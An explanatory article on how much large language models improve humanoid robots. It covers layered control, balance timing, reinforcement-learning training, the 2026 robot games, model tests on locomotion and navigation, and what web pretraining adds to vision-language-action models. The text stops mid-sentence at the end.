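# How much large language models improve humanoid robots, and how far the current hype is justified

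## The parts of a humanoid robot and where a language model fits

A humanoid robot is a machine shaped roughly like a person, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs, though some models roll on wheels and some have simple grippers instead of hands. The shape is appealing because houses and factories have stairs, door handles and shelves at human height, and a robot with human proportions could in principle use them as they are. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) add in *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* that a robot with a humanlike body can also learn from recordings of people, which are plentiful.

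A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that learns from very large amounts of text, and now usually images too, and produces text, code or numbers. Since 2022 roboticists have been connecting LLMs to robots, hoping that the models' broad knowledge of kitchens, tools and spoken requests will make robots more flexible than conventional programming has. How much this helps depends a good deal on which part of the robot the model controls.

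### The body

A humanoid has two jobs. Locomotion means moving the whole body from place to place, mostly by walking. Manipulation means moving or changing objects, mostly with the hands. Doing both at once is harder than doing either alone, because lifting a load shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what its arms can reach.

Electric motors drive the joints. A robot's degrees of freedom are the independent ways it can move, and their number is roughly the number of powered joints. The Chinese company Unitree sells the G1, a 35-kilogram humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, from $13,500. The basic version has 23 degrees of freedom: six in each leg, five in each arm, one in the waist and none in the hands. A more expensive version can be fitted with three-fingered hands that have seven powered joints each and, as a further option, touch sensors. At the industrial end, Boston Dynamics'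 *atlas spec sheet* (2026) lists 56 degrees of freedom for Atlas, which is 1.9 metres tall and can keep lifting 30 kilograms, compared with two or three for the G1's arm.

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) distinguishes the total number of joints in a hand from the number that the robot can drive independently. The two counts can differ, since a finger with three joints that all curl on a single motor has only one active degree of freedom.

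The robot senses its own body through encoders, which measure the angle of each joint, and inertial sensors, which register tilt. Motor current gives a rough estimate of force. The G1 senses its surroundings with a depth camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. Touch sensing varies more from robot to robot. Atlas has it in the fingers and palms. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the American company Figure, describes fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams and palm cameras that show objects when the hand blocks the view from the head.

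The remaining parts are a battery and a computer. By their makers' figures, the G1 runs for about two hours and Atlas for four, or two with heavy lifting, after which Atlas swaps its own battery. Walking takes a lot of energy. Gu and colleagues put the energy used, per unit of weight and distance, above 0.7 for current humanoids and at 0.2 for people. The G1's standard computer has an eight-core processor. The largest language models need far more computing power than that, so they run in a data centre and the robot connects to them over a network.

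### The software between camera and motor

In robotics, a policy is the program, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Humanoids tend to have several policies stacked in layers. The layers differ most in control rate, the number of new commands a policy issues each second, measured in hertz (Hz).

Figure describes its three-layer control system in unusual detail. The bottom layer is a whole-body controller that keeps the robot balanced while it carries out commands from the layers above. It sends motor commands at 1,000 Hz and has 10 million parameters (adjustable numbers), whereas large language models have billions. Figure trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, using more than 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. The middle layer is a second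 network that reads the cameras, touch sensors and joint angles and sets targets for every joint at 200 Hz. The top layer, which runs more slowly, interprets the scene and handles requests such as carrying the bowls to the counter.

Only the top layer of the robot's control system uses language. The balancing layer doesn't, and engineers built versions of it long before language models existed. Gu and colleagues describe the older method as the backbone of the field for three decades. It computes movements from equations for the robot's mass and limbs, planning a short time ahead and correcting as it goes. Figure says its trained controller replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. That is an advance in robot control, but it came from simulation and human motion data.

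A person can also replace the upper layers by controlling the robot remotely, called teleoperation, either to get a job done or to record training data. In *HumDex* (2026), an operator in a motion-capture suit and data gloves steers a G1 while watching through the robot's camera. Boston Dynamics lists teleoperation by virtual-reality headset as one of Atlas's standard operating modes. Viewers of a video of a robot doing housework therefore can't tell whether a person or software is choosing the movements unless the company tells them.

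### One request, four routes

Suppose someone asks a robot to clear a table with a cup, a plate and an empty can on it. A language model can help in four different ways.

The oldest is as a planner that picks from ready-made skills. Google researchers introduced SayCan in April 2022, and Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, describe the method. Their robot, a one-armed machine on wheels, had a list of 551 short skills such as "pick up the can". The skills shared trained policies, which took the short description as input and produced the matching movement. For every skill the system computes

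score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the request) × P(the skill will succeed, given the current scene)

The language model supplies the first probability. A separate network, trained on the robot's successes and failures, estimates the second from the camera image. Suppose the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 0.5 and "pick up the cup" 0.4, but no sponge is in view, so the second network puts the chances of success at 0.1 and 0.8. The products are 0.05 and 0.32, so the robot reaches for the cup. The system then adds that step to the text and scores the whole list again, repeating this until "done" scores highest. The language model plays no part in the grasp. If the cup slips, SayCan may not register the failure, because its only feedback from the scene is the next round of success estimates.

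Another route uses the language model as the starting point for a trained policy. A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images as input. Further training on robot data can teach it to output movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model (VLA). *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) coined the term. It represented each movement as a string of eight whole numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, one for how far it opens and one to signal the end of the task. Every number except the end signal had 256 possible values. The model processed these numbers as text, so it could learn them from robot demonstrations while continuing to train on web images and captions.

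If asked to clear the table, RT-2 would process a camera image and the request, output eight numbers, move the arm slightly, and then process a new image. The largest version did this one to three times a second. RT-2 had learned from the web what cups and cans look like and how people talk about them, but Brohan and colleagues say it learned no new motions that way. For example, it could not have learned to stack plates by reading about them if nobody had demonstrated the movement.

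A world action model is a related kind of robot policy, built on a model that predicts video, so it forecasts what will happen as well as choosing movements. *EVO-WAM* (2026) describes a joint form, in which one network generates both the coming video frames, such as a hand closing on the cup, and the actions meant to produce them. *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) covers three other designs, including one that uses video prediction only as an extra training task. These policies are easy to confuse with VLAs because they usually take written instructions too, but gains from learning to predict video don't count as gains from language training.

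In direct control, the language model chooses the movement targets itself, without a trained movement policy. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop of this kind for a pair of simulated arms. The model receives three camera views and the position of each gripper, and replies with a new position, angle or gripper opening for one arm or both. Ordinary geometry software works out the joint angles that put the gripper there. After the arm has moved, the model gets new images and a measure of how far the gripper ended up from its target. To clear the cup, the model sends a series of these replies to move the gripper above the cup, lower it, close it, lift it and move it across.

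Researchers had tried this with GPT-4 by 2024, with separate programs to help find objects. The approach drew wide attention only after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model outscored all 40 specialised policies on a public benchmark for robot arms. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, reports that Astra stops for seconds at a time between movements. An arm bolted to a table can stay still during these pauses, but a robot on two legs has to keep its balance. Hybrid control is therefore more practical for humanoids. The language model supervises, corrects or commands a trained policy that supplies most of the movement. In *HuGo* (2026), for instance, a language model writes a program that controls a simulated humanoid by sending commands to a fixed walking policy.

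HuGo also comes close to the remaining role, in which the model is an engineer's tool. The model writes code, rewards or simulations, and may finish before the robot moves. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) say in *When the World Is the Test Suite* that a written program has an advantage over step-by-step choices because engineers can store it, run it again from a different starting position and repair the part that failed. For the table, the model might write a routine that finds the cup's handle, define the reward a simulated robot gets for lifting the cup without tipping it, or generate a few hundred virtual kitchens for practice.

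In *Eureka* (2023), the best-known early case, GPT-4 wrote reward functions that matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one simulated set and on 15 of 20 hand-dexterity tasks in another. Newer coding agents can run the whole training cycle. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes a system called ENPIRE, in which agents reset a real scene, run a policy, check the outcome and refine the policy, reaching 99 percent success on dexterous jobs such as organising a box of pins. A policy trained this way can be small and fast, so the language model's slowness no longer matters once training is done.

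### What counts as an improvement

A language model's contribution is the difference between a robot's results with the model and without it, using the same body on the same task. The most useful result to compare is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task.

Ahn and colleagues ran this comparison for SayCan. Across 101 requests in a mock kitchen, the robot succeeded 74 percent of the time. Success fell to zero when the researchers fed the request straight to the robot's skill policy, and to 9 percent when they matched it to the known commands with the most similar wording. These are weak baselines because the policy had learned only short commands, and a hand-written planner would have been a stronger one. The researchers also swapped the language model while keeping the robot and its skills, which is a more informative test. With FLAN, an older and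 smaller model, the robot succeeded 61 percent of the time, so the better language model added 13 percentage points.

Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller policy trained on the same robot data that did not start from a vision-language model. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but RT-2 succeeded about twice as often with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms. Because the models also differed in size and design, the researchers trained a 5-billion-parameter version of RT-2 from scratch, and it did very poorly. That supports the case for pretraining, though the robot data alone may have been too little to train a network that large. Neither SayCan nor RT-2 ran on a humanoid, and neither experiment provides evidence about walking.

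When engineers use a language model as a tool, its benefit may be best measured in working time. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) randomly split eight employees, none of them roboticists, into two teams that programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls, one with its model Claude and one without. On the four tasks that both teams finished, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other took 361. One pair of teams is a very small sample, but Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, later had a newer Claude do the same four tasks alone in under ten minutes, which is hard to attribute to chance. However, these were tasks such as connecting to a camera and detecting the ball. Claude still failed to bring the ball back in a controlled way, and the experiment did not involve the dog's low-level movement.

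A talking robot does not provide this kind of comparison. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* describes an inspection robot dog that the software firm Levatas connected to ChatGPT. Workers could ask it in plain English which readings had been out of range on its last patrol. This is useful because they don't have to search a spreadsheet, but it did not improve how the dog walked. Stefanie Tellex, a roboticist at Brown University, told the magazine half-jokingly that "the language understanding is amazing, and the robots suck."

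A robot can also fail when the language model's plan is sensible. When Ahn and colleagues gave SayCan 21 requests involving drawers, such as putting drinks away, the plan was right every time, but the robot carried it out in only 33 percent of cases because its skills for handling the drawer kept failing. Models also cannot reliably judge whether the robot has done the job. Li and colleagues cite a test of 13 systems that use vision-language models to judge whether a robot's attempt succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would score 0.5.

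## Walking and balance: what the timing allows and what experiments found

A robot on two legs is always falling a little, and its controller has to catch each fall early. How early follows from a short calculation. The usual simplification treats a standing robot as an inverted pendulum, with all its mass at a single point at height h, on a weightless leg that pivots at the ankle. When that point drifts a horizontal distance x from its place directly above the ankle, gravity pulls it further out:

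acceleration of x = (g/h) × x

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. If the robot starts at rest with a lean of x₀ and does nothing about it, the lean after t seconds is

x(t) = x₀ × cosh(t/τ), where τ = √(h/g)

The function cosh soon behaves like an exponential, so the lean then grows by a factor of about 2.7 every τ seconds. With the mass at a height of 0.8 metres, τ is 0.29 seconds. A lean of 1 centimetre becomes 3 centimetres in half a second and 20 centimetres in just over one second. By then the mass is beyond the toes, where the ankles cannot bring it back, and the robot has to take a step or fall. Because τ grows with the square root of height, doubling the height gives the robot only 41 percent more time.

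Language models were far too slow for this in July 2026, when Berman, Ilie and colleagues tested a dozen of them on robots for the AI company Anthropic. *Claude plays robotics* (2026) puts the control rate needed to drive a legged robot's joints in real time at roughly 83 Hz, or one command every 12 milliseconds. The models managed 0.2 to 0.4 Hz, or one command every 2.5 to 5 seconds, even without reasoning first. With high reasoning settings, a typical answer took 15 to 60 seconds. In 2.5 seconds the pendulum formula multiplies a lean by more than 3,000, so a robot that waited that long would have to start within about 0.06 millimetres of perfect balance to stay inside the 20-centimetre limit.

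Balancing the pendulum alone doesn't require 83 Hz. A lean that starts from rest grows by only 6 percent in a tenth of a second, so ten corrections a second might be enough for a gentle sway. Controlling every joint is more demanding because a foot hitting the floor changes the forces in the legs within milliseconds. But even ten corrections a second is 25 times the rate that the fastest of those models could deliver.

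### Giving the slow model a slower job

Engineers work around the delay by changing what the language model decides. A motor command for the left ankle is out of date within hundredths of a second, but an instruction to walk forward at half a metre per second can stay valid for several seconds, as long as the robot stays upright. A whole-body controller keeps it upright without help from the language model.

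In *TANGO*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a layered system of this kind that lets a real Unitree G1 follow written directions through cluttered rooms. The robot streams its camera images to a server, where a vision-language-action model based on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model runs once every half second. Each run returns the next 15 poses, with a target angle for each of the 29 joints. The robot's onboard computer converts these poses into a smooth sequence at 50 Hz. It also runs a trained motion tracker, which compares the sequence with readings from the joint sensors and corrects the motors about 200 times a second. If somebody bumps into the robot, the tracker can respond within a few milliseconds, but the large model may not run again for up to half a second. The G1 completed a 30-metre route through a real office, although the team had trained it to navigate entirely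 in simulation.

In TANGO, the large model has more control over the body than in most layered systems, though the tracker still handles balance. The model can turn the robot sideways for a narrow gap or make it crouch under an obstacle, which a speed command alone can't specify.

Faster inference would help such robots. If the model answered in a tenth of a second, the robot could stop for a child who ran in front of it or change its route halfway through a stumble, and it would spend less time standing still between decisions. But speed alone would not enable the model to coordinate joints. Berman and colleagues tested coordination separately from speed by freezing the simulator in their balance tests while each model generated its answer. The models still mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly.

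### How humanoids learned to walk and run

The fast controllers underneath come largely from reinforcement learning in simulation. Engineers begin with a virtual copy of the robot with the same masses, joint limits and motor strengths. They connect it to a small policy network, which receives the joint angles, the body's tilt and a desired speed, and returns a target for each joint. At first the network's outputs are close to random, so the virtual robot collapses at once.

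A reward function then scores every moment. A typical one adds points for matching the desired speed and keeping the body upright, and subtracts points for wasted energy, jerky movement and falls. Many engineers also add points for resembling recorded human motion. The policy's aim is to maximise the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. Berman and colleagues used a common default of 0.99, at which a reward 100 steps ahead counts for 37 percent of an immediate one. In a policy that acts 50 times a second, a fall two seconds from now therefore still weighs heavily on the present step.

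Many copies of the robot practise at once. After each batch, the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The most popular algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps these changes small so that a lucky run doesn't ruin a gait that already works. At its usual setting, it gives no extra credit for changing an action's probability by more than 20 percent in one update.

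A policy trained in a single idealised simulation tends to fail on a real robot because it comes to depend on details that the simulator gets wrong. Engineers therefore randomise the physics. One virtual robot walks on a slippery floor, another carries an extra kilogram, a third has a weak knee motor or a delayed sensor, and the simulator shoves all of them from time to time. A policy that copes with the whole range has a good chance of coping with the real robot, as it would with one more variation. However, training for such a wide range can make the policy slow and cautious.

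Finally, the engineers freeze the network, copy it to the robot's computer and test it. If the real legs move differently from the simulated ones, they correct the simulator and train again. None of these steps requires a language model.

### The robot games of August 2026

Race times at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing from August 22 to 26, 2026, show how far this kind of training has come. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. The best time a year earlier was 21.50 seconds, and Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58. According to People's Daily Online's *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (2026), the best 400-metre time fell from 88.03 seconds to 38.15, and the best 1,500-metre time fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22. Both new times are also faster than the human records.

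The developers credit stronger bodies as well as better training. In 华龙网's *百米8.86秒！机器人运动会何以跑出新极限？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the centre's motion-control specialist Han Gang says the joints of his team's 1.8-metre robot were rated at 300 newton-metres of torque in 2025. Ratings of 800 are now common in the industry, he says, and he thinks hardware sets the limit on what a robot can do. The team also collected recordings of people running at higher speeds and trained the robot with a combination of imitation and reinforcement learning.

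Tiangong Omni, one of the centre's smaller robots at about 1.35 metres tall, won its 400-metre class in 45.66 seconds with its body tipped forward and both hands in front of its face. Han told the Chinese outlet Cover News that nobody had designed this posture. The engineers had started with a normal human running style, but the training rewarded speed, and the policy developed the posture through repeated trials in simulation. In Han's interpretation, which is plausible but was made after the event, fast arm swings put a heavy load on the shoulders and heat the joints, while the robot's stronger waist and legs can balance it by twisting.

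Whether the robots ran autonomously depended on the event. The Beijing Municipal Government (2026) announced in April that the 100 metres would be fully autonomous, and *Autonomous athletes* (2026), a Beijing Review article, describes how Tiangong Ultra switched from following lane lines to locating itself on a map. The under-19 football tournament banned remote control once the whistle had blown. The evidence for the other races is less direct. A referee told the Global Times, in the report republished by People's Daily Online, that many events had previously relied on remote control and that more robots now compete autonomously, especially in running. However, the April announcement mentions full autonomy as a rule only for the 100 metres. *Humans and Robots to Run Same Course* (2026), from the Beijing Municipal Government, reports that only 38 percent of the teams in Beijing's robot half-marathon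 in April used autonomous navigation.

Nothing in the developers' accounts suggests that the robots used a language model in the races. Guo Yijie, who leads the development of Tiangong Ultra, divides the centre's software into a "cerebrum" for planning and a "cerebellum" for motion control. In 千龙网's *开赛两天连超人类纪录！解析天工Ultra如何竞速突围* (2026), Guo says that the athletic events test the cerebellum, while the household, shop and factory events test both. The system could still include a language model, but it would have very little to do in a sprint down a mapped lane. Engineers may also have used one to help write their code.

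The records are good evidence about motors and motion control on a flat, prepared track, but weaker evidence about reliability. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) describes the 100-metre finalists collapsing one by one after the finish line, with helpers carrying some away on stretchers. Only one team completed the 4×100-metre relay. *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) quotes Guo as saying that falls are normal in competition and that the robots also train to get up again. Guo told the Beijing News that turning high performance into high stability and reliability still needs work.

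### Language models at the joints

In Anthropic's tests from the month before the games, language models had to produce the movement instead. Berman and colleagues used simulated versions of two Unitree robots, the G1 humanoid with 29 joints and the four-legged Go2 with 12. The models had to get each robot up from a collapsed position and, separately, keep it balanced from an upright start. They could choose motor commands one step at a time, or write a Python program that then controlled the robot at full speed without them. Most combinations of model and task had 35 trials.

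No model got the humanoid up from the floor, but newer models kept it upright better than older ones when it started on its feet. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all wrote programs that balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds, which the researchers considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. Google's Gemini 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote programs that were about as good, but did far worse when they had to choose each motor command themselves. With direct commands, Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced but couldn't make it stand up.

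Two seconds is seven time constants for the pendulum in the calculation at the start of this section, so a humanoid that stayed up that long would have to be actively correcting its balance. A quadruped's two seconds are less impressive because it has four spread feet and doesn't topple from a small lean. The skill was also fragile. The researchers reset the simulation between attempts, and only a few models achieved solid balance on the first try. When the quadruped was allowed to start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it onto its feet.

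Having the language model write a program removes the delay, so the failures on the humanoid must have another cause, possibly the difficulty of writing the program. Han told Cover News that engineers often found it very hard to write out the equations properly for older, equation-based controllers. A language model that writes a balance program from scratch is attempting much the same job, for 29 joints at once.

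The models did better when a trained gait controlled the legs. They sent the simulated quadruped a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and looked through its camera from time to time. Across eleven navigation tasks, Mythos Preview scored up to 54 out of 100 and Opus 4.6 about 40. The models could complete simple errands, such as finding a table marked with a blue X, but consistently failed when they had to keep track of their position for long. These scores are not on the same scale as those from the standing tests, and none of the eleven tasks used the humanoid, so the results support the case for layered control but don't show how much it would help on two legs.

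### GPT-6 Astra on an obstacle course

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months after Anthropic's study, and the robot maker Galbot soon tested it on a simulated G1. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026), a trained tracker balanced the robot, and Astra described the movement for the tracker to follow. That job normally belongs to PASSAGE, a specialised trained motion generator. Each answer covered half a second in 25 frames. Each frame contained 65 numbers, which gave the height, tilt and speed of the body and the position and speed of all 29 joints. Astra therefore had to produce 1,625 numbers per answer, all consistent with one another.

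Both systems had the same course and the same route guidance, with the goal about nine metres away. Success meant getting within half a metre of the goal.

| Motion generator | Outcome | Simulated time | Progress towards goal | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASSAGE | Reached the goal | 13.18 s | 8.62 m | 0.50 m |
| Astra, attempt 1 | Fell | 9.80 s | 1.56 m | 7.56 m |
| Astra, attempt 2 | Stopped for lack of progress | 20.28 s | −0.02 m | 9.14 m |
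| Astra, attempt 3 | Stopped for lack of progress | 8.00 s | 0.01 m | 9.10 m |
| Astra, attempt 4 | Stopped for lack of progress | 8.48 s | 0.16 m | 8.96 m |
| Astra, attempt 5 | Ran out of time, still upright | 30.00 s | 2.60 m | 6.52 m |

The last attempt needed 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2 hours and 46 minutes in total for 30 seconds of movement. Each call produced 0.12 seconds of motion, so Astra would have had to answer about 330 times faster to keep up with a real robot. PASSAGE needs about 0.08 seconds for each plan.

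The simulator paused during every call, as in Anthropic's study, so the delay did not cause the failures. The Galbot team attributes them to references that did not describe a coherent movement. Every joint angle can be within its limits even when the legs' stepping speed doesn't match the body's intended travel speed. A robot whose tracker follows such a reference closely may march on the spot, hit something or fall over.

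Five failures on one course are weak evidence for a general conclusion, particularly since the attempts were not independent. Astra carried notes from each attempt to the next, and before the fifth it also received a clip of a walking motion from another course. The clip may have contributed more to the improvement than experience did. The task was also unusually hard for a language model. In Galbot's tests on a separate benchmark, HumanoidBench, Astra did well on several tasks where it only had to choose speeds and body targets for trained controllers.

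Good references are hard to produce with simpler methods too. The Galbot team tried two more compact formats, using ordinary formulas instead of Astra. With the better one, which specified only the pelvis, wrists and ankles, the robot reached the end point and stayed there in 4 of 12 runs. None of the 24 runs across the two formats met the strict standard, which also limited how hard the robot could hit obstacles. PASSAGE's success on the matched course is therefore a real achievement of specialised training.

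### Language models that train the walker

A language model can also help before the robot takes a step, when the model's slowness matters much less. Writing reward functions is a natural use because they are short programs that engineers otherwise tune by hand. In 2023, *Eureka* introduced a method that later work followed. GPT-4 proposed several reward programs, the system trained a policy with each, and GPT-4 then revised the best program using the training statistics.

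Anthropic gave the models in its study a broader version of this job. Each had four hours, a graphics processor and a view of the simulation, and could choose the reward, the training conditions and the design of the policy network. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the most competent policies, and the Claude models improved from one generation to the next. The stronger models did reasonably well at getting the quadruped to stand, but all of them failed with the humanoid.

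The models worked under tight limits by professional standards, which restricts what the humanoid result can show. By default they could run up to 32 simulated robots in parallel, while Figure used more than 200,000 for its whole-body controller, and their policies could have at most 200,000 parameters, compared with Figure's 10 million. A human engineer might also have struggled under these limits, and the study had no human team for comparison. Its simpler control problems are somewhat better evidence of the models' skill at training policies. On most of them, nearly every model got worse results by training a policy than by writing a controller directly. Berman and colleagues point out that training requires connected choices about the reward, the environment and the schedule, and that each round takes longer to test.

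Newer projects also use language models to prepare training data. TANGO started with 1,263 virtual indoor scenes and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to remove the poor ones, which left 578. Other software planned paths through these scenes and generated the walking motions, adjusting them to avoid obstacles, and a trained tracker checked that the robot could perform them. Gemini then looked at images from each walk and wrote the directions a person might have given. The process produced 64,633 examples and took 211 hours of processor time. Gemini saved a great deal of human labelling, but it did not generate the walking motions.

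These indirect contributions are real and could grow quickly as coding agents improve, but how much they help humanoid walking is still unclear. A fair test would be to train the same robot twice with the same computing budget, once with rewards from experienced engineers and once with rewards from a language model, and compare the two policies on the physical robot.

### Finding the way

Language models have a stronger record at deciding where to walk. The Galbot team tested Astra in simulated buildings, where it could move in steps of 25 centimetres and turns of 30 degrees. It received a single forward-facing camera image, with no map, position signal or depth measurement. It had to follow written directions in two test sets, R2R and RxR, and find a named type of object in two others, MP3D and HM3D. Each set had 50 episodes. The team ran five specialised navigation models on the same episodes,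 though one model has no results for the object searches.

| Test set | Astra's success rate | Best specialised model's success rate | Astra's score weighted by path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2R, written directions | 78% | 70% | 65% |
| RxR, written directions | 92% | 72% | 77% |
| MP3D, object search | 56% | 20% | 22% |
| HM3D, object search | 82% | 66% | 44% |

The lead on R2R is four episodes out of 50 and could be chance. The 36-point lead on MP3D is much harder to dismiss as chance, although the comparison somewhat favours Astra. Two of the specialised models had to use Astra's camera settings instead of their own, and a third ran without the planner that normally directs its exploration.

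The right-hand column shows a weakness in route efficiency. It multiplies each success by the length of the shortest route divided by the distance travelled, so a robot that wanders scores lower. On MP3D, Astra's successful searches averaged only about 40 percent of the ideal efficiency. Unlike following written directions, searching requires a robot to remember where it has already looked. On a battery-powered humanoid, the detours would shorten its running time.

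The simulator also carried out every step perfectly, with no legs to coordinate and no risk of a fall. When Berman and colleagues let several models, all older than Astra, steer a physical Go2 with a trained gait, none completed one loop of the office corridors. Some missed a turning or lost track of whether they had already taken it. In one run, Opus 4.6 classed a small bin as safely off to the left, then steered the robot straight into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered towards its target's reflection in a glass door until the researchers stopped it. In the simulated version of these tasks, the most helpful aid was a compass reading in degrees next to each camera image, which raised the score of every model configuration they tried.

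## What language training adds to robots that learn from demonstrations

Reinforcement learning in simulation suits walking because a simulator can reproduce legs and a floor fairly well. Cloth, plastic packaging and sticky drawers are much harder to simulate, so most robots learn to handle objects by copying people. An operator remotely controls the robot through a task many times, and a policy learns to reproduce the recorded movements. Many leading policies of this kind are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn from web images and text before any robot data.

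### How a VLA is built

The American company Physical Intelligence developed two of the best-documented VLAs, π0.5 from April 2025 and π0.7 from April 2026. The company tested them on arms with two-fingered grippers, some mounted on wheeled bases, and other researchers have since adapted π0.5 to humanoids. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer model as two connected networks. The larger is Google's Gemma 3, a vision-language model (VLM) with 4 billion parameters. The smaller, called the action expert, has 860 million parameters and turns the VLM's internal signals into movements. Other developers are building much larger VLAs. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes one with 552 billion parameters.

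Each robot example in the training data contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, an instruction such as "open the fridge door" and the movements that followed. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average of

log P(recorded movements | images, joint positions, instruction)

The policy therefore learns what the operator would probably do next. Nothing in this formula rewards the robot for getting the fridge open.

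The model produces movements in short sequences called action chunks. In π0.5 a chunk covers one second and contains 50 successive targets for each of the robot's 18 or 19 degrees of freedom, so about 900 numbers. The action expert generates them all together by a method called flow matching. During training, the software mixes a recorded chunk with random noise:

noisy chunk = τ × recorded chunk + (1 − τ) × noise

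where τ lies between 0 and 1. The action expert learns which direction leads from the noise back to the recorded movement. When the robot is working, the action expert starts from pure noise and follows that direction in ten small steps, or five in π0.7. This is useful when there are several good ways to move. If half the operators reached round a vase on the left and half on the right, a network that learned the average would knock the vase over, but flow matching can settle on one side.

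*π0.5* (2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, the VLM learns to predict movements as text while still training on web data, much as RT-2 did. The second adds the action expert. About 400 hours of the data came from wheeled robots doing housework in around 100 homes, and additional data came from other kinds of robot.

When asked to put the dishes away, π0.5 first writes a short instruction for what to do next, such as "pick up the plate", and then generates a chunk of movement to carry it out. π0.7 executes only the first 15 or 25 timesteps of each chunk (0.3 to 0.5 seconds on most of its robots) before it generates a new one from fresh images.

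### Familiar and unfamiliar objects

Physical Intelligence trained versions of its π0.5 model without some of the data to find out which data mattered. In one test, the robot had to pick out a named object from five in front of it and put it in a drawer or sink. The company's summary of the work, *π0.5* (2025), reports how often the robot went for the right object and how often it succeeded.

| Training data | Familiar kinds: right object | Familiar kinds: success | New kinds: right object | New kinds: success |
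|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from various robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No home data from stationary robots | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

The familiar kinds of object included tongs and cups. The new ones were a funnel, a pill bottle, two lighters and a pair of safety goggles. The full model did better on the new objects than on the familiar ones, so the new ones may have been easier to pick up.

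Web data made almost no difference with familiar kinds of object but added 20 percentage points with new ones. Most of that gain came from recognising the object. Without web data, the robot chose the right new object in 80 percent of attempts and succeeded in 74 percent, so it completed about 93 percent of the attempts that began correctly. With familiar objects, the same model completed about 95 percent of such attempts, so it could evidently move a new object, such as a funnel, once it had identified it. Data from other robots mattered far more and improved both kinds of result.

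Results were similar for whole household tasks, such as making a bed or putting laundry in a basket. Each version of the model had ten trials on each of four tasks, and leaving out the web data made no statistically significant difference, though forty trials per version could easily miss a modest benefit. Web data did significantly improve how well the model chose its next step.

These experiments understate the total contribution of language training, because every version started from a VLM already trained on web data. They measure only what more web data adds during robot training. The version of RT-2 trained from scratch did very poorly, which suggests that the initial pretraining contributes much more.

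### Replacing the vision-language model

Another approach is to change the VLM while keeping the same robot data and action network. *VLM4VLA* (2026) points out that most earlier research concentrated on the policy network and overlooked the choice of VLM. When *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) changed only the VLM's weights, keeping the same demonstrations and training budget, success rose by 7.6 to 21.4 points, depending on the comparison.

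However, the better weights came from a VLM with extra training for physical tasks, so the result shows that the VLM is important, but not that a better chatbot makes a better robot. The improved policy succeeded in 92.5 percent of trials on one simulated benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, but in 7.6 percent on another, RoboDojo, where it still ranked sixth. A high score on one set of tasks is a poor guide to how a VLA will do on a harder set.

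General knowledge from the web is nowhere near enough on its own to control a humanoid. *HuGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connected VLMs to a simulated Unitree G1 through a pretrained whole-body controller. It tested three common VLA designs on HumanoidArena, a set of seven tasks that includes kicking a football, opening a door and sitting on a sofa. With the VLM frozen and only the action network trained, the designs succeeded in 0, 24 and 30 percent of 420 trials each. Retraining the whole model raised success to 55, 58 and 60 percent. The VLM may well have recognised objects such as the sofa from the start, but its internal signals were a poor basis for controlling the robot until training on robot movements changed them.

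### Writing out the next step

Some VLAs describe their next actions in text before they move. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a model that can break a request to sort clothes by colour into written steps, some as small as moving the gripper slightly to the left, and then turn each step into a movement. Writing the steps draws on the VLM's training on language and images, and turning a step into a movement is simpler than going straight from the request to motor commands.

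The team tested the same model with and without this written reasoning, alternating between the two on the same robots, and found a "sizable" gain on tasks with several steps. The main measure was a progress score, which gives partial credit. A robot that sorts four out of five garments scores well even though it has failed the task, so the gain in completed tasks could be smaller or larger.

The 2025 π0.5 experiments suggest that much of the benefit of written steps comes from training on them. One version was trained on examples labelled with written steps but didn't write any while working. It came second to the full model, ahead of versions that used other sources for the steps. A version trained without the labels did significantly worse. GPT-4, which chose steps from a list without any training on robot data, came last. Researchers have since tested the far stronger GPT-6 Astra alongside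 trained policies.

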